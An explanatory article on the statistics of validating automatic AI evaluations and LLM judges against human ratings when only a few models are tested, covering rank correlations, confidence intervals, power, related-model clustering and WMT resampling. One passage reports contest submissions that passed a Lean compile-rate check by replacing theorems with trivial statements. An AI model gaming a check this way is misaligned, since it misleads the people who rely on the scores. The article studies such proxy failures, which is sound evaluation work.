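# Statistical Power of Validating AI Evaluations Against Human Judgments on Few Models

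## How an automatic evaluation is checked against human judgments

An automatic evaluation scores the outputs of AI systems with a program instead of human raters. The program may count the words that a machine translation shares with a human one, or mark answers to a fixed set of test questions (a benchmark). It may also be a language model that grades other models' outputs, called an LLM judge. Any such score is a proxy for quality as people would judge it, used because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. A system is a model or pipeline that the evaluation compares, and an item is one test input with a system's output on it.

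To validate an automatic evaluation, its developers collect human ratings for a few systems and report how closely the automatic scores agree with them. They usually make a claim such as "our metric correlates 0.9 with humans". A typical example is *CineRecon* (2026), a benchmark of cinematic reconstruction by AI agents, which reports the Spearman correlation, a correlation of rankings, between human and automatic win rates over 12 models. Both win rates put Opus 5.5 first and GPT-6 Astra second on all three qualities the benchmark scores. Other checks use fewer models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of how language models handle little-known facts, had three graduate annotators label the answers of four models. The LLM judge matched their labels on 90 to 93% of answers and ranked the models in the same order, so the paper treats the judge as "a reliable basis for our model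 comparisons".

These numbers are the justification for leaving human raters out of later evaluations. *Achieving Accurate Conclusions in Evaluation of Automatic Machine Translation Metrics* (Graham and Liu, 2016) describes machine translation metrics as a substitute for human assessment. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), from a long-running evaluation campaign for search systems, calls automated assessment "a reliable run-level surrogate for manual evaluation." *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of the harm that a chatbot's long-term memory can do, used an LLM judge to score 18 models. People reviewed the test samples, but the reported failure rates are based on the judge's scores. The median rates were 53% for irrelevant memories leaking into answers and 97% for undue deference to the user's beliefs.

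The systems a proxy later scores are rarely the ones its developers checked it on. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, point out that people almost always apply a metric to new systems and new inputs, and rely on the assumption that these resemble the old ones. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that many studies had measured how well language models align with human annotators, but none had directly addressed when such alignment justifies replacing the annotators.

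### Two tables of scores

Suppose *n* systems each produce an output on the same *m* test inputs. The proxy scores fill a table with one row per system and one column per item, and the human scores (the human reference) fill a second table of the same shape. Write $x_{ij}$ for the proxy's score of system *i* on item *j*, and $h_{ij}$ for the human score of the same output. Averaging along each row gives

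$$X_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}x_{ij},\qquad H_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}h_{ij}.$$

Each system now has one pair of numbers, $(X_i, H_i)$, and the correlation across the *n* pairs is the system-level correlation. A reported "0.9 with humans" nearly always refers to this correlation. Deutsch and colleagues present it alongside an alternative that skips the row averages. The alternative correlates proxy and human scores across the systems for each input (one column of the tables), then averages the *m* results. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) uses the same two tables and formulas, so the set-up has stayed in use through several generations of proxy.

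Averaging the human scores leaves only one data point per model. In *MAGAR* (2026), a study of agents that assemble mechanical parts through a graphical interface, three experts each scored 120 outputs from each of 16 models, for a total of 5,760 scores. Averaging over experts and then over outputs reduced these to 16 points, which were used to calculate the Pearson correlation of 0.985. Scoring ten times as many outputs would have made each average more precise, but *n* would still have been 16.

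BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2001, scores a machine translation by the short word sequences it shares with reference translations. It became the standard proxy for human judgment in machine translation. Graham and Liu recount that the original experiments in its favor reported correlations with human assessment over samples as small as five, made up of three translation systems and two human translators. The annual Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) later ran much bigger human evaluations, but in the four campaigns that Graham and Liu reviewed, the number of systems per language pair still ranged from 5 to 22.

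### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Three coefficients are in common use, all ranging from −1 to 1. Their definitions are not specific to AI: Kuzmanovski, Todorovski and Džeroski (2018) give the same three for gene-expression data in *Extensive evaluation of the generalized relevance network approach*.

Pearson's *r* measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (X_i-\bar X)(H_i-\bar H)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (X_i-\bar X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (H_i-\bar H)^2}},$$

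where $\bar X$ and $\bar H$ are the means over all systems. Adding a constant to every proxy score leaves *r* unchanged, so a judge that is one point too harsh on every system can still reach 1. A high *r* can also hide a bad miss on one system. In *FindLink* (2026), a study of models that assess connections between scientific findings, the LLM judge and the human reviewers had a correlation of 0.958 over 12 systems on a scale from 0 to 5. One of the 12, Hunyuan-7B, got 3.48 from the reviewers and 2.25 from the judge.

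Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's formula applied to ranks instead of scores. Without ties it reduces to

$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between system *i*'s rank under the proxy and its rank under the human reference. The symbol $r_s$ stands for the value in a sample and ρ for the value in the whole population of systems, although many papers print ρ for both.

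Kendall's τ counts pairs of systems. If *C* is the number of pairs that proxy and humans put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders, then, again without ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

To see how the three relate, suppose the human raters and the proxy compare five systems and disagree only about which of A and B is better.

| System | Human average (1–5) | Proxy average (0–100) | Human rank | Proxy rank | d² |
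|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 71 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3.8 | 74 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3.3 | 60 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 2.9 | 52 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 2.2 | 41 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 2, so r_s = 1 − 6·2/(5·24) = 0.9. Of the ten pairs of systems, nine have the same order in both columns and one does not, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Pearson's *r* is 0.97, because A and B have close scores on both scales and their swap barely weakens the linear relationship. The same data give 0.8, 0.9 or 0.97 depending on the coefficient, so a reader who compares results across papers has to check which one each paper used.

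The example also shows how coarse Spearman's coefficient is with few systems. With five systems and no ties, it moves in steps of 0.1, and it equals 0.9 only when one neighboring pair is swapped. With 20 systems, swapping one neighboring pair lowers the coefficient from 1 by just 0.0015, and the squared rank differences have to total about 133 to lower it to 0.9. The same coefficient of 0.9 therefore reflects quite different amounts of agreement depending on the number of systems.

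With three systems, Spearman's coefficient can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compares three systems per language and sensibly presents its coefficients as rank agreement rather than correlation in the usual statistical sense. The coefficients are still easy to get wrong. For Fongbe, a West African language, the human averages were 2.20 for Gemini, 1.05 for GPT-4o and 1.03 for Claude. BLEU also ranked Gemini first but put Claude ahead of GPT-4o, which gives a coefficient of 0.5 by the formula. The paper reports 1.0 because every metric identified the best system. The difference between 0.5 and 1 depends on a gap of 0.02 between the human scores for GPT-4o and Claude.

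### Uncertainty, and agreement on single outputs

A correlation over a handful of systems is an estimate, and another handful would have given another value. The usual way to express this is a confidence interval, a range that comes from a method with a known success rate: over many repetitions, 95% of the 95% intervals contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% belongs to the long run of intervals and not to any single one. *FindLink* is among the papers that print an interval, and it runs from 0.854 to 0.989 for the 12 systems. (The width depends mainly on *n* and on the coefficient itself, by formulas that belong with the calculations for small samples.)

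Power is the probability that a study detects a real effect. It matters most when a result looks negative. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a comparison of human and LLM ratings for qualitative research, the Spearman correlation over five models was 0.60 with a *p*-value of 0.28. If the ratings were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero in about 28% of such samples. Greenland and colleagues explain that a large *p*-value shows only that the data would not be unusual if there were no effect, and the data may fit many other hypotheses equally well. The result therefore does not show that the ratings are unrelated. Five models are too few to distinguish a mediocre judge from a good one, and the paper attributes the lack of significance to the small number of models.

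An interval or power calculation for the system averages does not describe item-level agreement, which is how often, or how strongly, the proxy and humans agree on single outputs. *HandWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate video of hands, reports both system-level and item-level agreement. The ranking correlation over 11 models was 0.964. When human raters clearly preferred one of two videos, the automatic scores agreed with them 81.7% of the time, counting an automatic tie as half. This gap is expected because averaging cancels errors that favor no system in particular. The 81.7% is the relevant figure for someone who wants to use the proxy to pick the better of two videos.

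### Three questions behind one coefficient

A sentence like "the proxy correlates 0.9 with humans" can answer any of three questions, and readers slide easily from one to the next:

- Do the proxy and the human raters agree about these systems?
- Would they agree about other systems of the same kind?
- Would they agree about new systems, or about systems that someone has optimized against the proxy?

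When an automatic evaluation is compared with human judgments on a fixed set of systems, the uncertainty in their agreement comes from the items and the raters, and more ratings reduce it. Five systems can be enough if no one wants to rank any others. Estimating agreement on other systems of the same kind means treating the tested systems as a sample, so only testing more systems makes the estimate more precise.

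Analysts have confused uncertainty in the human scores with uncertainty from the choice of systems. For its 2015 campaign, WMT published confidence intervals computed by resampling the human scores while keeping the set of systems fixed. Graham and Liu recomputed them with a standard method that treats the systems as the sample. The metric DREEM had a correlation of 0.883 over 15 English-to-Czech systems. The lower end of its published interval was 0.006 below that estimate, and the lower end of the recomputed interval was 0.206 below it. The narrow interval fairly reflected how precisely WMT had measured the human scores of those 15 systems, but it was not evidence of how DREEM would do on 15 others.

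No interval accounts for new or optimized systems, because every method for computing one assumes that future systems come from the same population as past ones. A model with a new architecture, or one trained to raise the proxy score, may not come from that population. Increasing *n* does not solve this problem if all *n* systems are from the old population.

An automatic measure can rank systems almost exactly as human experts do even when the experts reject most of the outputs it accepts. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked AI systems to translate theorems from ordinary language into code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A common proxy for success is the compile rate, the share of outputs that Lean accepts as valid code. Across six systems, the ranking by compile rate agreed almost perfectly with the ranking by mathematicians (Spearman correlation 0.99). Yet the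 mathematicians accepted only 17.8% of the compiled outputs as faithful to the original theorem. The systems' compile rates ranged from 4.5% to 55.6%, and given that wide spread, Han and colleagues call the ranking "a coarse test".

Twenty-seven teams took part in a public contest that used an early version of the benchmark. In the contest, the compile rate correlated at only 0.41 with a stricter automatic score that checks the meaning of the theorem, and no team was in the top five on both measures. Many submissions that did poorly on the stricter score had replaced the theorem with a trivial statement that compiles. The 0.41 is not a correlation with human judgment, and the stricter score is also imperfect. Over the original six systems, its ranking agreed less with the mathematicians' ranking (0.82) than the compile rate's did. Still, replacing the theorem with a trivial statement is clearly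 a failure, and the compile rate counts it as a success.

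## What a rank correlation over a few systems can show by calculation

Researchers can partly judge whether a proxy would agree with human raters about other systems of the same kind by calculating from the number of systems tested and the size of the rank correlation, without considering what the proxy measures. The calculation assumes that the tested systems are independent draws from a larger population, which is often untrue of language models from the same few companies.

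### Counting orderings

If a proxy is worthless, meaning its ranking of the systems is unrelated to the human ranking, then every ordering it could produce is equally likely. With *n* systems there are *n*! orderings (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), and exactly one matches the human ranking. Four systems have 24 orderings, so a worthless proxy ranks them perfectly with probability 1/24, or 4.2%.

The usual test is two-sided, so a perfectly reversed ranking counts as just as surprising as a perfect match. That doubles the *p*-value of a perfect match to 2/24, or 8.3%, so no result over four systems can reach the conventional 5% level. This applies to the four-model match in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. The judge's agreement with the annotators on single answers is better evidence than this match.

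Five systems can be ordered in 120 ways. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a perfect match passes with a p-value of 2/120, or 1.7%, but any weaker match fails. Swapping one neighboring pair gives a Spearman coefficient of 0.9. There are four such swaps, so five orderings, including the perfect match, reach 0.9 or more. OnlineStatBook's *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)* works through this case. The one-sided p-value is 5/120, or about 4.2%, and the two-sided p-value is twice that, so a coefficient of 0.9 fails the two-sided test.

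A one-sided test is defensible because nobody expects a serious proxy to rank systems backwards. A perfect rank correlation over four systems and a correlation of 0.9 over five would then both pass the 5% threshold, each with a *p*-value of 4.2%. But the analyst has to choose the one-sided test before seeing the data, and halving the *p*-value adds no information about the proxy.

With six systems, 12 of the 720 orderings reach 0.886: the perfect match, five orderings with one neighboring swap, and six with two separate swaps. Doubling gives 24/720, or 3.3%. The next value down is 0.829, and including it raises the *p*-value to 5.8%, so the threshold at six systems is 0.886. The same counting puts the threshold at 0.738 for eight systems, 0.648 for ten and 0.521 for 15, in the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*. (The two-sided 5% values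 are in the column headed 0.025.)

Exact values for Spearman's rank correlation are easy to get. Ramsey (1989), in *Critical Values for Spearman's Rank Order Correlation*, noted inaccuracies in the tables of introductory textbooks and published exact thresholds for up to 18 pairs. The CRAN package *Spearman's Rank Correlation Test*, written for the statistical language R, has the exact distribution for up to 22 pairs.

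Many papers still rely on an approximation that treats a rescaled coefficient as if it followed Student's *t* distribution. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* gives a *p*-value of 0.28 for its correlation of 0.60 over five models, which is what the approximation yields. By counting, 21 of the 120 orderings reach 0.60, so the exact value is 0.35. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of whether more capable language models make worse forecasts, switched to exact tests for its small subsets of models because of this problem. Over five Anthropic models the correlation between capability and forecast accuracy was −0.82. The approximation made that *p* = 0.09, and the exact test made it 0.13. (The paper calls 0.13 the floor for five models, which is a slip. Its own formula for the floor, 2/*n*!, gives 0.017.)

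*A robust Spearman correlation coefficient permutation test* (2024) argues that the test of zero correlation in most statistical software is theoretically incorrect and performs poorly in small samples. Strictly, counting orderings tests whether the two rankings are independent, and two quantities can have zero correlation without being independent. For a proxy checked on only a handful of systems, this problem matters less than the fact that even a valid test establishes little.

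Showing that a proxy is not worthless establishes little, because almost anything that grows with general capability will have some correlation with human ratings across a mixed set of models. Release date probably would, but it is a poor way to choose between two new models. The coefficient needed to reject worthlessness also falls as *n* rises, and with 18 systems 0.472 is enough. The thresholds also assume a single proxy, not the best of several tried on the same systems.

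### A confidence interval, step by step

An interval is more informative, because its lower end shows how bad the proxy could plausibly be. The standard method goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. Near 1 the coefficient has a lopsided distribution, since it has a lot of room to fall and almost none to rise. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale near the ends so that the errors become roughly normal. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, supplied the variance that suits Spearman's coefficient. For $r_s = 0.9$ over ten systems, the calculation goes like this:

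1. Transform the coefficient: $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r_s}{1-r_s}=\tfrac12\ln 19=1.472$.
2. Find the standard error: $\sqrt{\frac{1+r_s^2/2}{n-3}}=\sqrt{\frac{1.405}{7}}=0.448$.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors down and up, which gives 0.594 and 2.350.
4. Transform both ends back with $\frac{e^{2z}-1}{e^{2z}+1}$, which gives 0.53 and 0.98.

Readers can check their own code against a test case in R Documentation's *Confidence interval for a Spearman correlation*, in which 15 pairs with a coefficient of 0.870 give an interval from 0.584 to 0.964.

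| Systems | 95% interval if r_s = 0.9 | 95% interval if r_s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 to 1.00 | −0.59 to 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.41 to 0.99 | −0.11 to 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.04 to 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.72 to 0.97 | 0.32 to 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.81 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.83 |

A reported rank correlation of 0.9 over five systems is compatible with no relationship. With ten systems, an observed 0.9 does exclude zero, but the intervals for 0.9 and 0.7 still overlap over most of their length, so the data can hardly separate an excellent proxy from a mediocre one. Testing against zero is less useful than calculating how many systems it takes for an observed 0.9 to exclude a correlation too low to accept. By the same formula, it takes 10 systems to exclude a true correlation of 0.5, 18 to exclude 0.7, and 42 to exclude 0.8.

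Pearson's *r* usually has a narrower interval than Spearman's coefficient. Its variance on the transformed scale is 1/(*n* − 3), and with 12 systems this reproduces the interval that *FindLink* printed. In the earlier example of five systems, where the proxy and humans disagree only about A and B, Spearman's coefficient is 0.9, with an interval from −0.17 to 1.00. Pearson's *r* for the same ten numbers is 0.975 before rounding, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.00, which looks like a much stronger result.

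The gain depends on the assumption that the two sets of averages follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, which nobody can check with five points. Spearman's interval requires only that some order-preserving rescaling of each axis make the data bivariate normal. Bonett and Wright also repeat a 1938 recommendation to use Fisher's interval for Pearson's *r* only with 25 or more observations.

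### Does the interval cover what it should?

Simulation can check whether these intervals achieve their nominal 95% coverage. Bonett and Wright drew 20,000 random samples for each combination of true correlation and sample size, and compared three variance formulas. With 20 observations and a true correlation of 0.9, intervals from their own formula contained the true correlation 95.1% of the time, compared with 92.4% for a 1957 formula by Fieller, Hartley and Pearson and 92.6% for one that Caruso and Cliff proposed in 1997. At a true correlation of 0.95, coverage fell to 94.0%, 89.5% and 90.8%, respectively.

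The newer formula did well in this simulation, but the smallest sample was 20. In other simulations, with samples of ten and true correlations of 0 or 0.5, coverage is still about right or slightly high, even for skewed data. Validations of proxies tend to have a very small *n* and a very high coefficient, and the evidence is weakest for that combination.

The limited later evidence suggests caution. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) simulated 90% intervals for several rank coefficients. Coverage was generally close to 90%, but it was further off for untransformed intervals in some small samples with a strong correlation (0.8). Fisher's transformation reduced this error, so the paper recommends it. Evans, whose online calculator offers four versions of the Spearman interval, warns that all four have poor coverage with fewer than 25 observations or a correlation above 0.9.

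The calculator's default replaces the 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the *t* distribution. This widens the interval for a correlation of 0.9 to 0.41 to 0.99 with ten systems, and to −0.83 to 1.00 with five. The choice of multiplier matters little with 50 systems, but with five it moves the lower end by more than 0.6, which is a good reason not to take either interval literally. With so few systems, Spearman's coefficient changes in coarse steps that no smooth curve describes well.

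The method gives no interval at $r_s = 1$, because its first step divides by 1 − $r_s$, which is zero, and the transformed value is infinite. Perfect agreement is a common result with four or five systems. The correlation is still uncertain in that case, since with five systems even the smallest possible departure from a perfect ranking gives an interval that includes zero. Bootstrap intervals, which come from redrawing the systems with replacement, do not help either, because two rankings that agree perfectly on all the systems also agree perfectly on every redraw.

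### How often a decent proxy would pass

A power calculation assumes a true correlation and finds the chance of detecting it. Suppose a proxy's true Spearman correlation with human judgment is 0.7 and a team tests it on eight systems. The observed coefficient must be at least 0.738 to be significant at the two-sided 5% level.

On Fisher's scale, the true value of 0.7 becomes 0.867 and the threshold becomes 0.946. The standard error is $\sqrt{1.245/5}=0.499$, so the threshold is 0.16 standard errors above the true value. A normal variable exceeds that point about 44% of the time, so the team is more likely to miss this proxy than to detect it, even though the proxy is informative.

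The same calculation gives a power of about 59% with ten systems, 70% with 12 and 82% with 15. These figures are approximate and probably a little optimistic, because the calculation gives 98% for 27 systems, whereas *STAMP* (2026), a study of how well image classifiers will do on unfamiliar data, put the power at 96.6% by simulation. In that simulation, power with 27 systems fell to 68% when the true correlation was weaker, at 0.5.

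Changing the coefficient does not avoid this problem. In *Effective use of Spearman's and Kendall's correlation coefficients*, Puth, Neuhäuser and Ruxton found in simulations that the two rank coefficients perform about as well as versions of Pearson's when testing whether any association exists.

Low power also inflates the correlations that reach significance. With eight systems, a positive coefficient must be at least 0.738 to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.7, every significant positive result overestimates it. If teams publish only the significant results, the literature will overstate the proxy's correlation with human judgments. The overestimate can be large, since by the same approximation a proxy with a true correlation of 0.7 will show 0.9 or higher in roughly one in nine studies of eight systems.

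### How many systems a precise estimate needs

Bonett and Wright turn the interval around to plan a study. For a 95% interval of total width *w* around an expected Spearman correlation ρ, the first approximation is

$$n_0=4\left(1+\frac{\rho^2}{2}\right)(1-\rho^2)^2\left(\frac{1.96}{w}\right)^2+3.$$

An interval 0.2 wide requires 23 systems if ρ is 0.9 and 128 if ρ is 0.7. The difference comes from the factor (1 − ρ²)², which reflects that coefficients near 1 vary much less from sample to sample.

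The first approximation is a little low when the correlation is high. With 23 systems, the interval around 0.9 is 0.222 wide instead of the desired 0.2. A second step multiplies *n* − 3 by the square of the ratio of the actual width to the desired width. That gives 28 systems, though trying each sample size in turn shows that 27 is enough. For a correlation of 0.7, the correct number is 129. An interval around 0.9 takes 16 systems if it can be 0.3 wide, and 86 if it must be 0.1 wide.

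The formula requires a guess at the coefficient, and if the guess is too high, the interval will be wider than planned. A team that expects 0.9 and tests 27 systems will get an interval from about 0.40 to 0.87 if the coefficient turns out to be 0.7, which is more than twice the planned width.

The corresponding sample sizes for Kendall's τ look smaller. Bonett and Wright list 49 observations for a confidence interval 0.2 wide around a τ of 0.7. But a τ of 0.7 indicates closer agreement than a Spearman correlation of 0.7, at least for normally distributed scores. The proxy misorders 15% of pairs at that τ, compared with about 25% at that Spearman correlation.

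### From a correlation to wrong decisions

Most people use a proxy to decide which of two systems is better, so the share of misordered pairs is easier to interpret than any correlation coefficient. If there are no ties, this share is (1 − τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, whatever the distribution of scores.

Pearson's *r* needs an assumption. Bonett and Wright give the link for a bivariate normal distribution, τ = (2/π) arcsin *r*, and substituting it yields

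$$\text{share of pairs misordered}=\frac12-\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

For *r* = 0.9 this is 14%, or about one pair in seven. It is 25% for *r* = 0.7, 10% for 0.95 and 4.5% for 0.99. (A Spearman correlation of 0.9 also comes to about 14%, after conversion with *r* = 2 sin(πρ/6).)

The same conversion shows how low the threshold for significance is. A coefficient of 0.472 is just significant with 18 systems, but a proxy whose true correlation was 0.472 would misorder about a third of pairs, compared with half for a coin flip. The conversion also makes the intervals easier to interpret. An observed correlation of 0.9 over ten systems is compatible with misordering 6% to 31% of pairs, and over 20 systems the range is still 8% to 24%.

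Averages like 14% include many easy pairs, in which one system is so much better that hardly any proxy could get them wrong. The errors pile up where the systems are close. In the bivariate normal model, let two systems differ by *g* standard deviations in human score, where the standard deviation is that of all the systems' averages. The proxy misorders them with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r\,g}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right),$$

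where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *r* = 0.9, a gap of two standard deviations almost guarantees the right order, with an error rate of 0.2%. At a gap of one standard deviation the rate is 7%, at half of one it is 23%, and at a quarter it is 36%. A developer comparing this month's model with last month's is usually at the small end of that scale. The headline correlation describes the whole range.

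### When the systems are relatives

The calculations so far count each system as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose instead that six systems are three pairs of siblings, such as two sizes of the same model from each of three companies, and that siblings are so alike that any ranking, human or automatic, puts them next to each other. A worthless proxy can then produce only 48 orderings instead of 720, because there are six ways to order the pairs and two ways to order the siblings within each pair (6 × 2 × 2 × 2).

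Seven of the 48 rankings reach the threshold of 0.886. Eight rankings put the three pairs in the right order, and only the one that swaps the members of every pair falls short, at 0.829. With the seven reversed rankings included, the worthless proxy passes the two-sided test 29% of the time, compared with 3.3% if the six systems were unrelated. The coefficient and the printed *p*-value would look the same in both situations.

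Real siblings are less alike than this, and a rough formula covers the cases in between. Suppose the systems come in families of *k*, the human averages of two siblings have a correlation of *a*, and their proxy averages have a correlation of *b*. The effective number of systems is then about

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\,ab}.$$

If *a* and *b* are both 0.7, twelve systems in four families of three give about as much information as six independent systems. For an observed Spearman correlation of 0.9, this lowers the bottom of the confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.13. The formula is an approximation for a proxy that is unrelated to human judgment, so for a good proxy it only roughly indicates the size of the problem.

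Biologists face the same difficulty with related species. Arcadia Science (2025) retells an argument from Joseph Felsenstein in which 200 species descend from two ancestors, each with 100 identical daughter species, so the effective sample size is two. The comparison with language models has some empirical support. *PhyloLM* adapted methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees to the outputs of 111 open-source and 45 closed language models. The resulting trees captured known relationships between models, and distance in the tree predicted benchmark performance.

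*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also provides direct evidence that related models make the same mistakes. It analyzed multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Sharing a developer was associated with more agreement on both leaderboards, as was sharing a base architecture on the larger one, where that information was available. However, the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures, so choosing one model per company does not guarantee independent errors.

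Validation suffers when the proxy makes the same error about related models. Mistakes that the models themselves share are not a problem if both the proxy and the human raters score them low. Kim and colleagues also found this kind of proxy error when they used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The judge inflated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider. A validation that included three models from that provider would then count a single bias as three independent observations.

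It is hard to say how large the correction should be for a particular set of models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that per-question accuracy among 17 vision-language models had an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, and concluded that the 17 have the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. That figure applies to pooling the models' votes on a question, not to the *n* of a validation study, which depends on how the proxy's errors cluster.

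Family names also don't reliably indicate how strongly two models correlate. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found correlations of 0.65 for Llama 3 8B, 0.53 for Mistral 7B and 0.44 for Gemma 7B. Pairs with a shared base tended to have higher correlations than other pairs, but the two distributions overlapped.

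A practical response is to repeat the analysis with one system per family, as *Is Capability a Liability?* did. Its 28 models came from 16 release lineages and seven providers, and they included the same Mistral checkpoint under two names and several sizes of one GPT-5 release. In one of its forecasting tasks, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.42 over all 28 models and −0.68 when only the most capable model of each lineage was kept. The paper then drew 10,000 random panels with one model per lineage. The correlation was negative in all of them, so the near-duplicates had not created the result.

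With one model per provider, the coefficient was −0.54 and the *p*-value rose to 0.22. Seven providers are too few for a correlation of that size to be statistically significant. Most validations of proxies start with far fewer than 28 models, and keeping only one per provider would leave them with very few. For studies with very few independent clusters of models, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating model-level results as descriptions of the tested models only and basing any generalization on the test items.

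## Resampling studies of past validation campaigns

The formulas for small samples assume that the system averages follow a bell curve, at least after rescaling. Resampling instead uses the data from an actual validation. The analyst draws a new data set at random from the old one, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The method is called a bootstrap if the draws are with replacement, so that the same system or item can come up more than once. The analyst then takes the middle 95% of the recalculated correlations as the 95% confidence interval.

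### What to redraw

Deutsch and colleagues distinguish three ways of redrawing the two tables of automatic and human scores:

- Redrawing items keeps the systems fixed. The interval is for the correlation that these same systems would have on other inputs.
- Redrawing systems keeps the items fixed. The interval is for other systems of the same kind on the same inputs.
- Redrawing both gives an interval for other systems on other inputs, which is how people normally use a metric.

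Resampling only the items gives no information about untested systems, but some questions don't require it. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) correlates scores across individual captions rather than system averages, so resampling the images suits its purpose.

Redrawing systems is right for system-level claims, but it works badly when there are few systems. Five systems allow only 126 different redraws, and the average redraw contains 3.4 distinct systems. In the earlier example of five systems with a Spearman coefficient of 0.9, the one disagreement, about A and B, appears only when a redraw contains both, which happens 42% of the time. Nearly all the other redraws show perfect agreement. Bonett and Wright's formula gives a 95% interval from −0.17 to 1.00, while working through every possible redraw gives one from 0.11 to 1.00. Drawing more samples would not change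 the second interval, because it already takes every redraw into account.

When a metric ranks systems exactly as human judges do, the bootstrap can give an interval of zero width. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) reports human judgments of 28 summarization systems on three data sets. Annotators checked, fact by fact, how much of a reference summary each system's summary contained. On SamSum, a set of 500 dialogues, eight systems were ranked in the same order by the annotators and by ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with the reference. Kendall's τ was 1.00, and a bootstrap over the eight systems would give an interval from 1 to 1, provided the coefficient ignores ties between copies of the same system.

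That interval is not credible. If ROUGE-2 had swapped one neighboring pair of systems, Spearman's coefficient would have been 0.976, and the formula would have given an interval of 0.82 to 1.00. Liu and colleagues also scored the same judgments with a penalty for summaries longer than the reference, and τ then falls to 0.64, meaning ROUGE-2 misorders five of the 28 pairs. Redrawing the dialogues as well as the systems would widen the interval somewhat, since two systems were less than one point apart on the 100-point human scale, but all of the added width would come from uncertainty about the items.

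### Too-narrow intervals at WMT

The organizers of the metrics task at WMT, the machine translation workshop, used a fourth kind of resampling, in which they redrew the human judgments 1,000 times and left everything else unchanged. They could not run the metrics on redrawn test sets because participants had submitted only their metrics' scores for the complete test set (Macháček and Bojar, 2013, *Results of the WMT13 Metrics Shared Task*).

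*Results of the WMT14 Metrics Shared Task* (Macháček and Bojar, 2014) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.909 ± 0.054 between BLEU and the human scores of five Czech-to-English systems, an interval from 0.855 to 0.963. Fisher's method gives a much wider interval, roughly 0.14 to 0.99.

Graham and Liu found two problems with the published intervals. The first is the ± sign, which wrongly implies that the correlation could be too low by as much as it could be too high. Nine of the 22 metrics in the Czech-to-English table had upper limits above 1, the highest possible correlation. The best metric, for example, had 0.993 ± 0.018. To show how sample correlations are actually distributed, Graham and Liu simulated a population of 10,000 translation systems with a correlation of 0.91 and repeatedly drew five of them. The resulting correlations had a long tail on the low side.

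The second problem is that redrawing the human judgments leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of systems, which is why DREEM's 2015 interval was so narrow. Graham and Liu fixed the first problem by recomputing the 2015 intervals without forcing them to be symmetric, but the new intervals were still far narrower than Fisher's. The table compares the resampled and Fisher intervals for BLEU in several language pairs. The Fisher intervals for 2014 were calculated by applying the formula to the published correlations.

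| Language pair and year | Systems | BLEU's correlation | Human judgments redrawn | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English, 2014 | 5 | 0.909 | 0.855 to 0.963 | 0.14 to 0.99 |
| Hindi to English, 2014 | 9 | 0.956 | 0.949 to 0.963 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| German to English, 2014 | 13 | 0.832 | 0.798 to 0.866 | 0.52 to 0.95 |
| English to Czech, 2015 | 15 | 0.936 | 0.931 to 0.940 | 0.81 to 0.98 |
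| English to German, 2014 | 18 | 0.216 | 0.170 to 0.262 | −0.28 to 0.62 |

The widths of the published intervals depend little on the number of systems. The interval for nine Hindi-to-English systems is about a fifth as wide as the one for 13 German-to-English systems. The organizers attributed the low correlation in the last row to the many systems of similar quality. The published interval for that row excludes zero by a wide margin, but Fisher's does not.

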